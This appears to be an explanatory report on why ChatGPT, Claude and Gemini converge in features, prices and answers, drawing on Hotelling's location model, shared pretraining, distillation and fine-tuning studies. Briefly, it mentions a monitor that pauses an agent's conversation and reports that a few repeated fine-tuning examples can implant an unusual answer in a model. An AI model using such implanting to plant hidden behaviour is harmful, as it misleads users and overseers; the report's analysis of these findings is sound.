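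The order in the first row depends on what counts as web search. Microsoft announced on 7 February 2023 that it was building ChatGPT into its search engine, Bing, according to Fortune's *OpenAI opens ChatGPT internet search to all users* (2024). Six weeks later OpenAI gave a small group of ChatGPT users plug-ins, add-ons that let the chatbot use other services. ETCentric's *OpenAI Adds Browser, Plug-In and API Support for ChatGPT* (2023) lists Expedia, Instacart and OpenTable among the first twelve outside partners. OpenAI also made its own web browser plug-in. ChatGPT search, the feature that most people know, arrived on 31 October 2024, and OpenAI extended it to all logged-in users on 16 December, according to its *Introducing ChatGPT search* (2024).

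Claude had no web search until March 2025. In *Claude can now search the web*, the software developer Willison (2025) wrote that ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok already had it, and that its absence from Claude was one of the main reasons to keep using other models every day. Meta AI also had web access by then, according to heise online's *Anthropic*. Anthropic extended search to every plan worldwide on 27 May.

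Memory also reached Claude late. Google let paying Gemini users save facts about themselves in November 2024, and from February 2025 Gemini could draw on their past chats. Claude became able to search past chats in August 2025 and began to build up a memory of users that autumn. The delay was longest for free users, who could save facts in Gemini from March 2025 but got memory in Claude only in March 2026. ChatGPT can also save facts and draw on past chats.

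Coding agents, which write and test software with little supervision, began as separate tools for programmers and are now included in ordinary subscriptions. Anthropic added Claude Code to its standard team plan in January 2026. In May, OpenAI added its equivalent, Codex, to the ChatGPT phone app on all plans, including the free one.

### How long do rivals take to follow?

The Decoder wrote in March 2025 that rivals usually copy a feature within weeks, and gave web search, deep research and canvas as examples. The dates support this for deep research. But Claude added web search about 20 weeks after ChatGPT did, and Gemini added canvas at least that long after ChatGPT.

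| Feature | Earlier release | Later release | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web search | ChatGPT, 31 October 2024 | Claude, March 2025 | 20 weeks |
| Deep research | Gemini, 11 December 2024 | ChatGPT, 2 February 2025 | 8 weeks |
| Use of past chats | Gemini, 12 February 2025 | Claude, 11 August 2025 | 26 weeks |
| Office agent that uses local files | Claude, 12 January 2026 | ChatGPT, 9 July 2026 | 25 weeks |
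| Link to the user's bank accounts | ChatGPT, 15 May 2026 | Claude, 5 November 2026 | 25 weeks |
| Documents edited with colleagues | Claude, 16 September 2026 | ChatGPT, 29 September 2026 | 2 weeks |
| Meeting notes | ChatGPT, 29 September 2026 | Claude, 12 November 2026 | 6 weeks |
| API credits with a subscription | Claude, 7 October 2026 | ChatGPT, 28 October 2026 | 3 weeks |

The table's dates give no good evidence that rivals have become faster at copying features. The gaps appear to shrink from about half a year to a few weeks, but mostly because the table ends in mid-November 2026. A feature launched in mid-September can appear in it only if a rival followed within about eight weeks, so the table leaves out any slower copies of that autumn's features. In November, for example, OpenAI launched ChatGPT Wallet, which lets a user's agent pay for purchases, and a rival might match it within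 a month or take until the summer. Among the features that rivals have had at least half a year to copy, four of the five gaps are between 20 and 26 weeks, and the exception dates from 2024.

The shortest gaps probably don't reflect copying. Few companies could design, build and test a shared document editor in 13 days, so OpenAI was almost certainly working on its version before Anthropic announced one.

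Companies also drop features that rivals have copied, so a feature checklist made in early 2026 would already be wrong in several places. OpenAI left canvas out of its newest models in May 2026, 14 months after Google added a canvas to Gemini, and moved editing into the chat. In June it began closing Pulse, ChatGPT's daily update, four weeks after Google launched a similar Daily Brief, and told users to schedule a briefing instead. OpenAI also shut down its web browser, Atlas, in August.

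### The office agents of early 2026

The best-known case of copying began on 12 January 2026, when Anthropic launched Claude Cowork, an agent, meaning a program that carries out a task of many steps on its own. The user gives Cowork access to a folder, where it plans the work and reads, edits and creates files. Axios' *Anthropic's Claude advances on more office worker tasks* (2026) gives the example of turning a pile of screenshots into a spreadsheet of expenses. *Anthropic launches Claude Cowork, a file-managing AI agent* (Nolan, 2026) reported that at first only subscribers to the Max plan, at $100 or $200 a month, could use it. Anthropic opened it to the cheaper Pro plan four days later and ended the trial period on 9 April.

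Perplexity, best known for its AI search engine, launched an agent called Computer on 25 February. It cost $200 a month and divided tasks among 19 models, according to Context Studios' *Perplexity vs Claude Cowork*. Microsoft announced Copilot Cowork on 9 March. *The Great Agent Convergence*, an unsigned article that seems to rewrite a story from the technology site The New Stack, adds three launches in April: a rebuilt Codex app from OpenAI, a set of agents for businesses from Google and a desktop app called Quick from Amazon. It calls these six products nearly identical and independent of one another. The article is a weak source and the only one here for the Microsoft and April dates, but its dates for Claude Cowork and Computer match those given elsewhere.

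The claim of independence does not fit the article's own details. Copilot Cowork runs on Claude, and Perplexity's Computer uses Claude Opus for its reasoning, so the first three products in the series all relied on Anthropic's models. Microsoft and Perplexity were Anthropic's customers as well as its competitors, and their products competed with Anthropic's while also helping to sell its models.

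Whether Anthropic was first is also debatable. OpenAI's *Introducing deep research* (2025) shows that ChatGPT had an agent that could operate a web browser by July 2025. In November, Google gave some Gemini subscribers an agent that could use Gmail, Calendar and the live web. Cowork's main addition was the ability to work on files stored on the user's computer. Anthropic was about six months behind OpenAI if any agent that completes office tasks counts, but about six months ahead of ChatGPT's general agent if only agents with access to local files count. However, Codex, OpenAI's agent for programmers, could use such files earlier.

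Agents that keep working between conversations came next, in a similar sequence. Google announced Gemini Spark in May 2026, OpenAI introduced "dots" on 29 September, and Anthropic opened a trial of Claude Duet on 21 October. All three were for paying subscribers, and each company described its agent as acting without waiting for instructions.

### Brands that share a model

A company that buys a model from a competitor still decides much of what the user experiences. It writes the standing instructions, chooses which files and tools the model can use, and sets the price and usage limits. Two products that share a model will probably give similar answers to a plain question, such as how long to boil an egg. Their answers can differ greatly when a question depends on the user's calendar, because one product may have access to it and the other may not.

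Microsoft has built AI products on other developers' models. Its new Bing ran on OpenAI's GPT-4 in early 2023. Access to current web pages set Bing apart from ChatGPT, but OpenAI's plug-ins soon gave ChatGPT the same access. Three years later, Microsoft was selling Copilot Cowork, which ran on Anthropic's model, while other parts of Copilot used OpenAI's. A Copilot user may therefore get something close to ChatGPT for one job and something close to Claude for another, without choosing either.

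Apple also plans to rely on a competitor. In January 2026, Apple and Google jointly announced that the next generation of Apple's models, including those for its assistant Siri, would build on Gemini. Someone who asks both Siri and Gemini for advice may then get two answers that both derive from Google's models.

Counting brands is misleading when assistants share models. Suppose a shop offers eight assistants, of which three run on Claude, two run on OpenAI's models and three each run on a model of their own. The customer can choose from eight sets of features and terms, but only five independent sources of answers.

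### What the subscription prices buy

ChatGPT Plus costs $20 a month, and its closest competitors, Claude Pro and Google AI Pro, have long cost about the same. Prices have also converged at the next tier, at $100 a month. Anthropic's Max plan already started at that price when Cowork appeared. OpenAI added a $100 version of its $200 Pro plan on 9 April 2026, and Google introduced a $100 version of its Ultra plan on 19 May. In September, OpenAI added a $500 plan that includes a faster version of its strongest model.

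Plans with similar prices can offer quite different features. Claude's Pro subscribers have had an office agent since 16 January, and OpenAI began giving one to Plus subscribers in July. Google limited its agent, Spark, to Ultra subscribers, who pay at least $100, and kept that limit when it brought Spark to the Mac at the end of June. For the first half of the year, Claude was therefore the only one of the three to offer an agent that could sort the files on a user's computer for about $20 a month.

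Usage limits make the comparison harder, because a company can change them without changing the price. On 29 September OpenAI announced smaller allowances for its work and coding agents on its $200 plan. A month later it cancelled the reduction and doubled the allowance of subscribers on the lower limit to match the rest. Until then, those subscribers had been paying twice as much per task as others on the same plan.

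OpenAI also uses limits to distinguish its own plans. In September it gave Plus subscribers up to three hours of voice conversation a day. The $100 plan, which cost five times as much, allowed up to 15 hours, and the $200 plan had no limit.

The model also depends on the price. Since October, users on the free plan and on Go, a plan below Plus, have had GPT-6 Luna, while Plus subscribers get GPT-6 Sol. Only Pro subscribers can select the strongest option, which runs on GPT-6 Astra.

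Free plans have become more generous at all three companies. ChatGPT's free users have had unlimited text chats since August 2026, though OpenAI still restricts files and images. Google gives everyone its latest fast model and some use of deep research. Anthropic has given free users memory since March and its tools for documents, slides and designs since September. Agents are still mostly limited to paid plans.

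Advertising is one of the clearest differences in terms. OpenAI shows adverts on its Free and Go plans, but not on Plus or more expensive plans. It extended adverts to Australia, New Zealand and Canada in April 2026 and to the United Kingdom in June. Anthropic's changelog up to mid-November and Google's up to the end of July record no adverts in Claude or Gemini. People who don't want to pay can therefore choose between chatbots with and without adverts, although the chatbots have similar features.

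### One name for different things

Features with the same name can do different jobs in different products, and a feature checklist would miss the difference. OpenAI and Anthropic launched meeting tools six weeks apart. ChatGPT's runs on a Mac, writes notes from what people say and then deletes the audio. Claude's joins a Google Meet call as a visible participant that answers questions and makes slides during the meeting. Someone who wants a private record would probably prefer ChatGPT's, and a team that wants help during the call would prefer Claude's.

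Deep research varied in the same way when it was new. Google promised a report within minutes, while OpenAI said its version took tens of minutes to do work that would take a person many hours. Anthropic's version could also search the user's files in Google Workspace (Willison, 2025). OpenAI let its version draw on any connected app only in February 2026.

The first table's row for outside apps does not show the largest difference. In September 2023, Gemini gained connections six months after ChatGPT, but they reached only Google's own services, such as Maps, YouTube and Gmail, while ChatGPT's plug-ins came from other companies. Google did not connect Gemini to OpenTable and Instacart until May 2026, more than three years after both had been among ChatGPT's first partners.

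Products that do the same job can differ in quality. All three companies sell agents for office work, but their models scored far apart on Artificial Analysis' long office assignment. Changelogs don't show this difference because they record when a company switched a feature on, not how often it works.

### Differences that remained in late 2026

The products still differ in image and video generation. Google has offered video generation in Gemini since April 2025, and since May 2026 its subscribers have been able to make and edit clips by describing what they want. OpenAI released a new version of its image generator in September. Claude can draw charts and diagrams and design slides, but Anthropic's changelog from August 2025 to November 2026 lists no comparable image or video generator. Anthropic copied or anticipated many other features in those months, so the gap is either deliberate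 or a low priority.

The companies handle personal information differently, most visibly health information. Anthropic turns memory on by default for individual users, but since August 2026 it has left topics such as health and beliefs out of Claude's memory unless the user opts in. OpenAI lets people connect their medical records to ChatGPT. Since September, the default setting has let ChatGPT use those records whenever they are relevant without asking each time, except before sensitive actions such as emailing them to someone. OpenAI said it chose this default because more than 70% of those users had already selected it. It also promises not to use the records to train its main models or to target adverts. Google leaves Gemini's access to Gmail and Photos off until the user turns it on. These settings cover different kinds of data, so they don't show which company is the most careful overall,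 but a user who accepts every default will share different things with each.

OpenAI's safety rules, like the guardrails on Claude Fable 5, affect what subscribers can do. A monitor may pause a conversation with GPT-6 Astra if its agents seem to have misunderstood the user's instructions. Subscribers can also lose access to a model entirely, as they did when Anthropic suspended Fable 5 on 12 June 2026, three days after launching it. Anthropic began to restore it on 1 July.

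The three products' ties to other software differ less than they did in March, when SMACNA described the products as heading in separate directions. Claude and ChatGPT both now work inside Microsoft's Excel and PowerPoint, and both can read a user's Google files. Google still has the deepest ties because it owns the office programs that Gemini works in. Its business subscription, from $14 per person a month, puts Gemini inside Gmail, Docs and Sheets and includes storage and a note-taker for video meetings. OpenAI and Anthropic can't match that package without building their own office suites, though their new tools for documents and slides are a start.

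The features subscribers get also depend on where they live. OpenAI launched dots for Pro subscribers in every supported region except the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. The bank account tools in both ChatGPT and Claude work only in the United States, as did ChatGPT Wallet when it launched in November. Many of the newest features that make the products look alike to American reviewers are not yet available to Europeans.

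## Why would rival developers build similar models and products?

A well-known economic explanation for why competing sellers offer much the same thing comes from Hotelling (1929), *Stability in Competition*. Hotelling asked where two shops would open along a street, and noted that the street could represent any quality on which tastes differ, such as the sweetness of cider. For chatbots, the street could run from terse and formal at 0 to warm and chatty at 1, with users spread evenly along it.

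Textbooks usually simplify the argument by fixing prices, so that everybody uses the nearest chatbot. If one chatbot is at 0.25 and the other at 0.75, each gets half of the users. But if the first developer moves its chatbot to 0.5, it keeps everyone on its left and wins everyone up to the midpoint between the two, which gives it a share of

$$\frac{0.5+0.75}{2}=62.5\%.$$

The other developer then does best by moving right beside it, so both chatbots end up in the middle with half the users each. Neither developer has gained anything, and the average distance between a user and the nearest chatbot has doubled from 0.125 to 0.25.

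Hotelling thought this pull towards the middle helped to explain why cars, furniture, churches and political parties were too much alike, though he also cited mass production, fashion and imitation. In his view, a newcomer does best with a product very close to the existing ones, plus a slight change that many buyers will see as an improvement, a description that fits many chatbot launches.

Hotelling expected a third seller to locate close to the first two. But if prices are fixed, three chatbots can't all stay in the middle. Each would have a third of the users, and any one of them could get 49% by moving from 0.5 to 0.48, which would give the others a reason to move too. Three leading developers might therefore keep shifting position without getting far apart.

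Developers have less reason to build similar chatbots if users with extreme preferences would rather go without one than compromise. Someone who wants very terse answers might stop using chatbots if both developers chose a middling style, and a developer that stayed closer to that preference would keep that user. Hotelling expected sellers in this situation to remain somewhat different, but less so than would suit their customers.

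### When developers also set prices

Hotelling let his shops choose both their prices and their locations. In *On Hotelling's "Stability in Competition"*, d'Aspremont, Gabszewicz and Thisse (1979) found a mistake in his analysis of prices. When the shops are close together, either can take every customer by slightly undercutting the other, so no pair of prices is stable. If the two shops are equally far from the ends of the street, Hotelling's price formulas hold only when both are outside the middle half, so they can't be used to show that the shops meet in the centre.

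In Hotelling's version, the cost of a poor match rises in proportion to distance. To get a model that works everywhere on the street, d'Aspremont and his co-authors made it rise with the square of distance. A user at distance $d$ from a chatbot loses $td^2$, where $t$ is the strength of taste. Someone twice as far from their ideal loses four times as much. The developers choose positions first and prices afterwards. If one chatbot is a distance $a$ from the left end, the other is a distance $b$ from the right end, and serving a user costs $c$, the first developer charges

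$$p = c + t\,(1-a-b)\left(1+\frac{a-b}{3}\right).$$

If the developers are at opposite ends, $a$ and $b$ are both zero and each developer charges $c + t$. If they are at the same spot, $1-a-b$ is zero, so the price falls to cost, as it does for petrol. The table shows the cases in between if $t$ is $10.

| Positions | First developer's price above cost | Its share of users | Its profit per user in the market |
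|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1 | $10.00 | 50% | $5.00 |
| 0.25 and 0.75 | $5.00 | 50% | $2.50 |
| 0.5 and 0.75 | $2.71 | 54% | $1.47 |
| Same spot | $0 | 50% | $0 |

When prices were fixed, moving from 0.25 to 0.5 won the developer 62.5% of users. Here it wins only 54%, because the other developer responds by cutting its price, and the first developer's profit falls by about two-fifths. Moving away from the rival is always more profitable than moving closer, so the two chatbots end up at opposite ends.

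### Free plans and $20 subscriptions

Most people who use chatbots pay nothing. New England Public Media's *What do you actually get when you pay for AI?* (2026) reported that about 3% of US households paid for AI in February 2026 and that OpenAI had about 50 million subscribers, no more than 6% of weekly ChatGPT users. A developer can't undercut a free rival, so Hotelling's fixed-price case fits free users well.

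The version without prices fits subscribers nearly as well, because the main plans all cost about $20 a month. As long as all three companies keep to that price, a developer that makes its chatbot more like a rival's need not fear a price war. The cheaper plans differ more: Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *ChatGPT vs Gemini vs Claude (December 2026)* (2026) lists ChatGPT Go at $8 and Google AI Plus at $4.99, and Claude has no equivalent. AI developers can also change usage limits, which changes the effective price of a task. The API market is closer to the version with prices, since software developers see different prices per token and can send their next request to another provider.

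Advertising strengthens the pull towards the middle. Without adverts, a free user is mainly a cost until they subscribe, but adverts make every extra user a source of revenue, so audience size matters more. *Press advertising and the ascent of the 'Pensée Unique'* (Jaskold Gabszewicz, Laussel and Sonnac, 2001) shows how newspaper editors who depend on advertising sometimes tone down their political message to attract a larger audience that they can sell to advertisers. According to *The Media and Advertising*, strong demand for adverts can bring competing media to the same position, while weak demand can push them too far apart because they want to avoid competing on subscription prices.

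On this reasoning, OpenAI, which shows adverts on its cheapest plans, has more reason to make ChatGPT inoffensive to everyone than Anthropic has with Claude. The incentive comes from the number of users, so it exists even if OpenAI keeps its promise that advertisers have no influence over the answers.

Unlike a newspaper's readers, a chatbot's users can ask it for a different tone. New England Public Media describes a subscriber, Jim Arnold, who made a version of ChatGPT called Francisco to teach him Spanish, and got it to speak more slowly and wait longer before replying. A developer can therefore put its default in the middle and still serve people near the ends. This makes the middle more attractive to developers and less bad for users than it is in Hotelling's street model, though most people probably never change the default.

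Later work helps to explain how similar developers can still charge more than cost. De Palma, Thisse and colleagues (1985), in *The Principle of Minimum Differentiation Holds under Sufficient Heterogeneity*, showed that any number of firms can cluster at the centre of the market and still profit on each sale if buyers' tastes vary enough. For example, a user who likes Claude's manner won't switch to a similar ChatGPT to save a dollar.

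In *Competition in Multi-characteristics Spaces*, Irmen and Thisse (1996) found that when products have several characteristics and one matters enough to buyers, firms differ as much as possible on that one and match each other on the rest. Prices need not fall as the other characteristics become more alike. For chatbots, the characteristic that matters most might be which software already holds a person's files, or how well the chatbot writes code. If so, the theory predicts nearly identical lists of features even among developers that have found a way to stand out.

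### General products, common tests and easy copying

Developers also build similar products because they can't predict what people will want. Kirby Plessas, who told New England Public Media that she pays for both ChatGPT and Gemini, uses chatbots to plan family parties and adjust cocktail recipes, and once used one to diagnose the motherboard of a broken wine cooler. No company would have designed a product for that combination, but a general model can do all of it, because one pretrained model can translate, summarise and write code with very little extra instruction. Supporting one more use therefore adds little to the developer's costs.

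A developer can serve many uses with one general model, whereas a restaurant that adds Italian food to a Thai menu needs another set of ingredients and skills. Specialising is also risky when demand changes quickly. When coding agents spread from programmers to ordinary subscribers, a developer with a general model could offer them too, while one that had built a chatbot only for essays would have had to start again.

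Public tests give every developer the same target. In November, Google advertised Gemini 4 Neon as first on a coding index, and its rivals make similar claims using similar tests. Benchmarks with right answers mostly reward quality, so competing on them should make models equally capable without making them alike in taste.

Tests that rely on votes can also make models' tastes more similar. Voters on Arena pay nothing for the answers, so the fixed-price version of Hotelling's argument applies almost exactly. Suppose that voters' tastes are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and each voter prefers the closer of two answers. An answer at 0.5 beats one at 0.2 by 65% to 35%, even if the people near 0.2 love the losing answer and the rest merely tolerate the winner. A developer that trains on votes like these will get a model that avoids the extremes. Hotelling made the same point about elections,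 where a party that takes a bold position pleases some people who would have voted for it anyway and loses other voters.

Copying is easy partly because patents do little to stop imitation of the largest models, as Azoulay and colleagues explain in *Old Moats for New Models*. Google researchers described the transformer in a freely available paper in 2017, much of the work in the field may be too abstract to patent, and patent offices move more slowly than AI does. Some companies apply anyway, on the small chance that a patent will prove very valuable. Developers also have a reason to copy each other's features. A missing feature can give users a reason to keep a second chatbot, as the lack of web search did for Claude users until 2025, and copying the feature removes that reason at a modest cost.

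Secrecy protects developers better than patents do. A company can keep its model's parameters, training data and fine-tuning methods secret. Developers also rely on skills that people learn by trial and error and can't easily write down, such as choosing the settings for a long training run. Azoulay and colleagues compare this with the early years of genetic engineering, when the science was public but the technique spread slowly, through long apprenticeships with the pioneers.

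Know-how also spreads between developers when employees change jobs. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021, and California, where OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta are all based, does not enforce most noncompete agreements. Azoulay and colleagues expected knowledge to circulate more as engineers changed jobs and AI talent became less scarce. Goldstein and Salib estimate that rivals trail the leaders by only about six months, which suggests that secrecy delays copying but does not prevent it.

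Generative AI may itself make rival products more similar. *AI as a Centripetal Technology* (Turegeldinova, Amralinova and colleagues, 2025) adapts Hotelling's model to firms that use generative AI in their products. In the model, as AI improves, products close to a common template become cheap to make, original ones become relatively expensive, and buyers notice the differences less. Each firm considers its own savings but not the loss of variety across the industry, so firms adopt more AI than would maximise their joint profit.

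Turegeldinova and colleagues cite a study of restaurants in Italy after the country banned ChatGPT in April 2023. The affected restaurants' social media posts became 2% to 15% less similar, and customers engaged with them more. The model describes companies that use AI rather than companies that sell it, so it applies to chatbot developers only to the extent that they use AI to design their own products.

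### The same text and the same design

Models from different companies compare time to a river, which none of these commercial pressures explains. The likelier causes are in how developers make the models. In pretraining, a developer trains a neural network to predict the next word in an enormous collection of text, mostly from the public web, books and social media. Each company collects and filters its own text, but they all draw on the same public web, so their collections must overlap heavily.

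Nearly all the leading models are also transformers, which use a method called attention to weigh how much each earlier word matters when predicting the next one. Azoulay and colleagues thought the transformer might be a dominant design, one that a whole industry adopts and improves in small steps until it begins to hold progress back. They mentioned alternatives such as liquid neural networks, which may need less computing and adapt more easily to new information, but declined to predict whether any would be widely adopted.

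Several studies have attributed similar errors to these shared inputs. *The Digital Afterlife of Empires* (2026) describes a test in which four models from competing companies gave 12,000 answers to questions about writing systems. All four wrongly credited scripts with some features and overlooked others, and their mistakes ran in the same direction. The original study had used only Claude, and the other models were added to check whether the errors were specific to it. The paper concludes that the errors come from the text on which all four models were trained.

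*Knowledge without Wisdom* (2026) presents a similar case in education. Models rated transcripts of school lessons on several aspects of teaching, such as language support. Their ratings correlated more with one another than with those of trained human experts. A model's ratings for different aspects also tended to rise and fall together, as if it were rating general teaching quality each time. The paper suggests the same explanation, that the models were all trained to predict the next word in internet text.

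*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) gives the most striking figures but perhaps the weakest evidence. GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini estimated the probability of each of 568 events whose outcomes were already known, and the errors of any two models had a correlation between 0.74 and 0.82. Each error is the forecast minus the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Because both models' errors include the same outcome, they correlate even if the forecasts are unrelated.

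Suppose that half of the events happened, and that two people guessed independently, with forecasts that varied around 50% by a standard deviation of 20 points. The outcomes have a variance of 0.25 and the guesses a variance of 0.04, so the correlation between the two people's errors would be

$$\frac{0.25}{0.25+0.04}\approx 0.86,$$

which is higher than any of the reported figures. The models surely did better than guessing, so the cases are not quite the same, but the correlation alone can't show that they reason alike.

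*The Oracle's Fingerprint* lists overlapping data, similar training on human feedback and similar architecture as possible causes. Comparing finished models can't separate these causes, because the models share all three. Architecture probably has the least effect on what chatbots say. Transformers trained on protein data predict the shapes of molecules and can't discuss everyday subjects, so the content has to come from the training text. A shared architecture may still affect which patterns the models learn most easily.

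### Learning from another model's answers

Distillation, which means training a model on another model's answers, can make models similar more directly. It is much cheaper than paying people to write the answers, and companies often do it with their own models. Parikh notes, for example, that DeepSeek distilled the reasoning of its R1 model into a chat model.

The student model learns the teacher's habits along with its skills, and it tends to lose the rare ones. Suppose a teacher compares time to a river in 80% of its answers, a thief in 19% and a glacier in 1%. The chance that 100 of its answers contain no glacier is $0.99^{100}$, or about 37%. A student trained on such a sample would not learn the glacier comparison unless it appeared elsewhere in its training data. Any model trained on that student's answers would be even less likely to use the glacier, while the river would remain through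 every round.

Developers sometimes train a model on the outputs of several "teacher" models so that it doesn't pick up one teacher's narrow range of answers. Jiang and colleagues warn that this may not work, because teachers from different companies often give similar answers. If five teachers usually give the same answer, combining them does little to preserve less common ones. Using several teachers should work better on topics where their answers differ.

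Distillation plausibly explains similarities between leaders and followers, such as the resemblance between Kimi K3's writing and Claude's. It explains similarities among OpenAI, Google and Anthropic less well, because their models are about equally good and they have less to gain from copying each other. They may still learn from each other indirectly, since people have posted chatbots' answers online since late 2022 and every developer that collects web text picks some of them up.

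### When does the sameness begin?

A pretrained model, known as a base model, continues whatever text it receives and doesn't reliably answer questions. Developers turn it into an assistant in stages, which they call post-training or alignment. They first train it on questions with good answers (supervised fine-tuning), then on pairs of answers labeled with the one people preferred (preference training). Finally, they use reinforcement learning to reward it for answers that a program confirms are correct.

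Many researchers have blamed post-training for the lack of variety, because finished assistants give less varied answers than base models do. Based on a three-step test, Fortier, Chen and West (2026) argue in *Is Convergence Inevitable?* that post-training mostly brings out a sameness the base model already has.

The first test measured the variety of answers after each training stage in four models whose developers publish a copy from every stage: two sizes of OLMo 3 and two of Tülu 3, which is built on Meta's Llama 3.1. Each copy answered the 100 open-ended questions from *Artificial Hivemind* 50 times. After supervised fine-tuning, the first stage, the 50 answers one model gave to a question already had an average similarity above 0.7 for most of the questions. The later stages raised it only slightly. The questions with the most uniform answers stayed much the same from stage to stage,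 with rank correlations between 0.87 and 0.99.

So preference training and reinforcement learning did not create most of the similarity. But a score just above 0.7 is weak evidence of repetition, since Schaeffer and colleagues found about the same score for answers that expressed different ideas. The comparison also starts after supervised fine-tuning, so it can't show whether that stage created the similarity or only revealed it.

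Fortier and colleagues next fine-tuned a small Llama 3.1 base model themselves. They used 950 general examples and 30 metaphors in the form "[topic] is a [something]". None of the metaphors was about the five topics they planned to test: time, nostalgia, doubt, language and hope. When they asked the model for 100 metaphors on each topic, one metaphor was clearly the most common for every topic except hope, where the answers were more varied. The examples had taught the model only the form of a metaphor, so its tendency to repeat particular metaphors must have come from pretraining.

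They then tried to change which metaphors the model used most. For each topic, they added a single metaphor to the training data and fine-tuned the model again from the start. When they added the metaphor the model already used most, it appeared in 48% to 92% of answers, depending on the topic. When they added the sixth most common, it appeared in only 1% to 12%. They also tried odd food metaphors, describing time as a sandwich, doubt as a piece of sushi and language as a potluck, but the model learned none of them. It still called time a river in 48% of answers and language a map in 34%.

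The paper's abstract goes too far in saying that fine-tuning can amplify convergence but not introduce it. When Fortier and colleagues repeated one food metaphor about time five to seven times in the training data, less than 1% of the examples, the model learned it. They reply that even one example is a generous test, because chatbots converge on many answers that never appear in their fine-tuning data. That is a fair defence of their main claim, but the result also means that a developer can deliberately implant an unusual answer with little effort. Developers use far larger sets of examples, and the study can't show whether five copies would still be enough or whether the metaphor would need to make up a similar share of the data.

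In the last step, the researchers tested base models, which had received no post-training. Given a plain opening ("Here is a metaphor about time: time is"), the models gave varied answers, comparing time to things as different as a rubber band and a worm. The answers were most uniform when the researchers added "Sure! Happy to help." in front, so that the text began like a chatbot's answer. The table shows each base model's most common metaphor and the share of answers that used it.

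| Topic | Llama 3.1 (Meta) | OLMo 3 (Allen Institute for AI) | Qwen3 (Alibaba) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | river, 87% | thief, 85% | thief, 76% |
| Doubt | shadow, 51% | shadow, 30% | shadow, 37% |
| Language | bridge, 21% | bridge, 56% | bridge, 43% |
| Nostalgia | time machine, 30% | blanket, 31% | ghost, 16% |
| Hope | light, 33% | candle, 29% | lighthouse, 34% |

Models from three developers give similar answers about doubt and language before they are trained as assistants, and their answers about hope are all sources of light. This is the best evidence here that pretraining causes similarity between different companies' models as well as within one model. Qwen3 needed less prompting than the others to settle on its most frequent answers. Fortier and colleagues suggest that its pretraining text may have included more material that resembles chatbot answers. If so, the models are already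 learning some of each other's style from the web.

Two of the three base models prefer to call time a thief, but about 80% of the answers that Schaeffer and colleagues collected from Google's, Anthropic's and OpenAI's chatbots included a river. Either larger models favour the river before post-training, or post-training moves different base models towards the same choice. Some evidence supports the second explanation, since Fortier and colleagues found that post-training sometimes changed a model's favourite. They think a base model has several common associations for each topic, and that the prompt or the fine-tuning data determines which one it uses.

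The dispute over whether post-training "causes" the sameness is therefore partly about what "causes" means. A base model imitates many kinds of writer, including some who would compare time to a worm. Post-training makes it imitate one kind, a helpful assistant with predictable tastes. Those tastes come from pretraining, but users interact only with the assistant. It is also unclear how pretraining produces them. A preliminary analysis found that how often a comparison appears in the pretraining text can't by itself predict which comparisons the model produces most.

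The study also covered only one kind of task and five topics. The researchers fine-tuned only one small model, and the largest model they measured had 70 billion parameters. They expect larger models to behave the same way but didn't test that.

### What could a developer change?

A developer could differentiate itself most easily through its features and terms, which it controls. Anthropic has done without an image generator, and OpenAI shows adverts on its cheapest plans. Being different would mean a smaller audience. On Hotelling's street, a chatbot that stays at 0.25 while its rival sits at 0.5 gets 37.5% of the users. A company could do well with that share, particularly if the users at its end of the street pay more. But the difference lasts only if rivals can't or don't want to copy it, so Google's ownership of Gmail and Docs is a more durable difference than any single feature.

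Post-training is the cheapest way to change what a model says. Fine-tuning on a few examples can change the answer to one question, but a developer can't write odd metaphors for every topic users might raise. Fortier and colleagues did not test whether changing the whole set of examples would shift answers more broadly, and they doubt that more varied examples would solve the problem.

Developers seem able to change a model's priorities this way. In the test that forced twelve models to choose between values, the choices differed systematically between companies, although the models were presumably trained on much of the same web text. A company could probably make its chatbot unusually frank or cautious much more easily than it could make the chatbot's ideas original.

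A developer could stop distilling from other companies' models, but it would then have to pay for its own examples, which would be hardest for the smaller companies that gain most from distillation. Changing the pretraining text would address a more basic cause of the similarity, but it would cost more. Azoulay and colleagues count access to large amounts of private data among the assets that set companies apart. But a model needs most of the public web to be capable, so exclusive text would usually supplement the shared text rather than replace it. If 5% of a developer's text were exclusive, the other 95% could still overlap with its rivals'. A new architecture would be the most expensive change, and there is little reason to think it would produce different opinions or metaphors from the same text.

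Even a developer that could produce more varied answers might not want to. Fortier and colleagues cite work by Shypula and others showing that models with preference training can do better than base models when quality counts as well as variety. Many of a base model's unusual answers are bad. Someone who asks for a line to put in a birthday card may prefer the river to the worm, and a voter on Arena probably would too.

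## Do users treat the chatbots as interchangeable?

Someone who saw no difference between ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini would use the cheapest and switch when a rival offered a better deal. Surveys, payment card records and traffic on OpenRouter provide evidence of whether people behave this way, which similar answers and matching feature lists can't show. On OpenRouter, a software developer can change models by editing one line of code.

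### A survey of enthusiasts

In *Beyond Benchmarks*, Awan, Munaf and Noor (2026) asked people in late 2025 which chatbots they used and why. They recruited respondents mainly through Reddit forums about AI, machine learning and productivity tools. They received 388 responses, and their main comparisons use the 237 submitted after they added DeepSeek and Mistral to the list of chatbots.

Of the 170 people who gave complete answers, 82.4% had used at least two chatbots in the past six months and 52.9% at least three. The table shows users' ratings, out of 5, for four of the chatbots.

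| Chatbot | People rating it | Overall satisfaction | Most important reason for choosing it | Technical tasks | Help with communication |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 45 | 3.80 | Suits their work | 4.00 | 3.37 |
| ChatGPT | 139 | 3.78 | Interface | 3.65 | 3.78 |
| DeepSeek | 40 | 3.78 | Word of mouth | 3.80 | 3.17 |
| Grok | 26 | 3.50 | Content policy | 3.31 | 3.19 |

Awan and colleagues conclude that people treat chatbots as interchangeable utilities. The nearly equal satisfaction scores are weak evidence for this, because people rated only the chatbots they used. A Thai and an Italian restaurant could both average 3.8 among their own customers even if few of those customers would swap. The groups are also small, so the data are compatible with a true gap of a third of a point between Claude and ChatGPT, in either direction. By comparison, only 0.85 points separate the best and worst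 of the seven chatbots in the survey.

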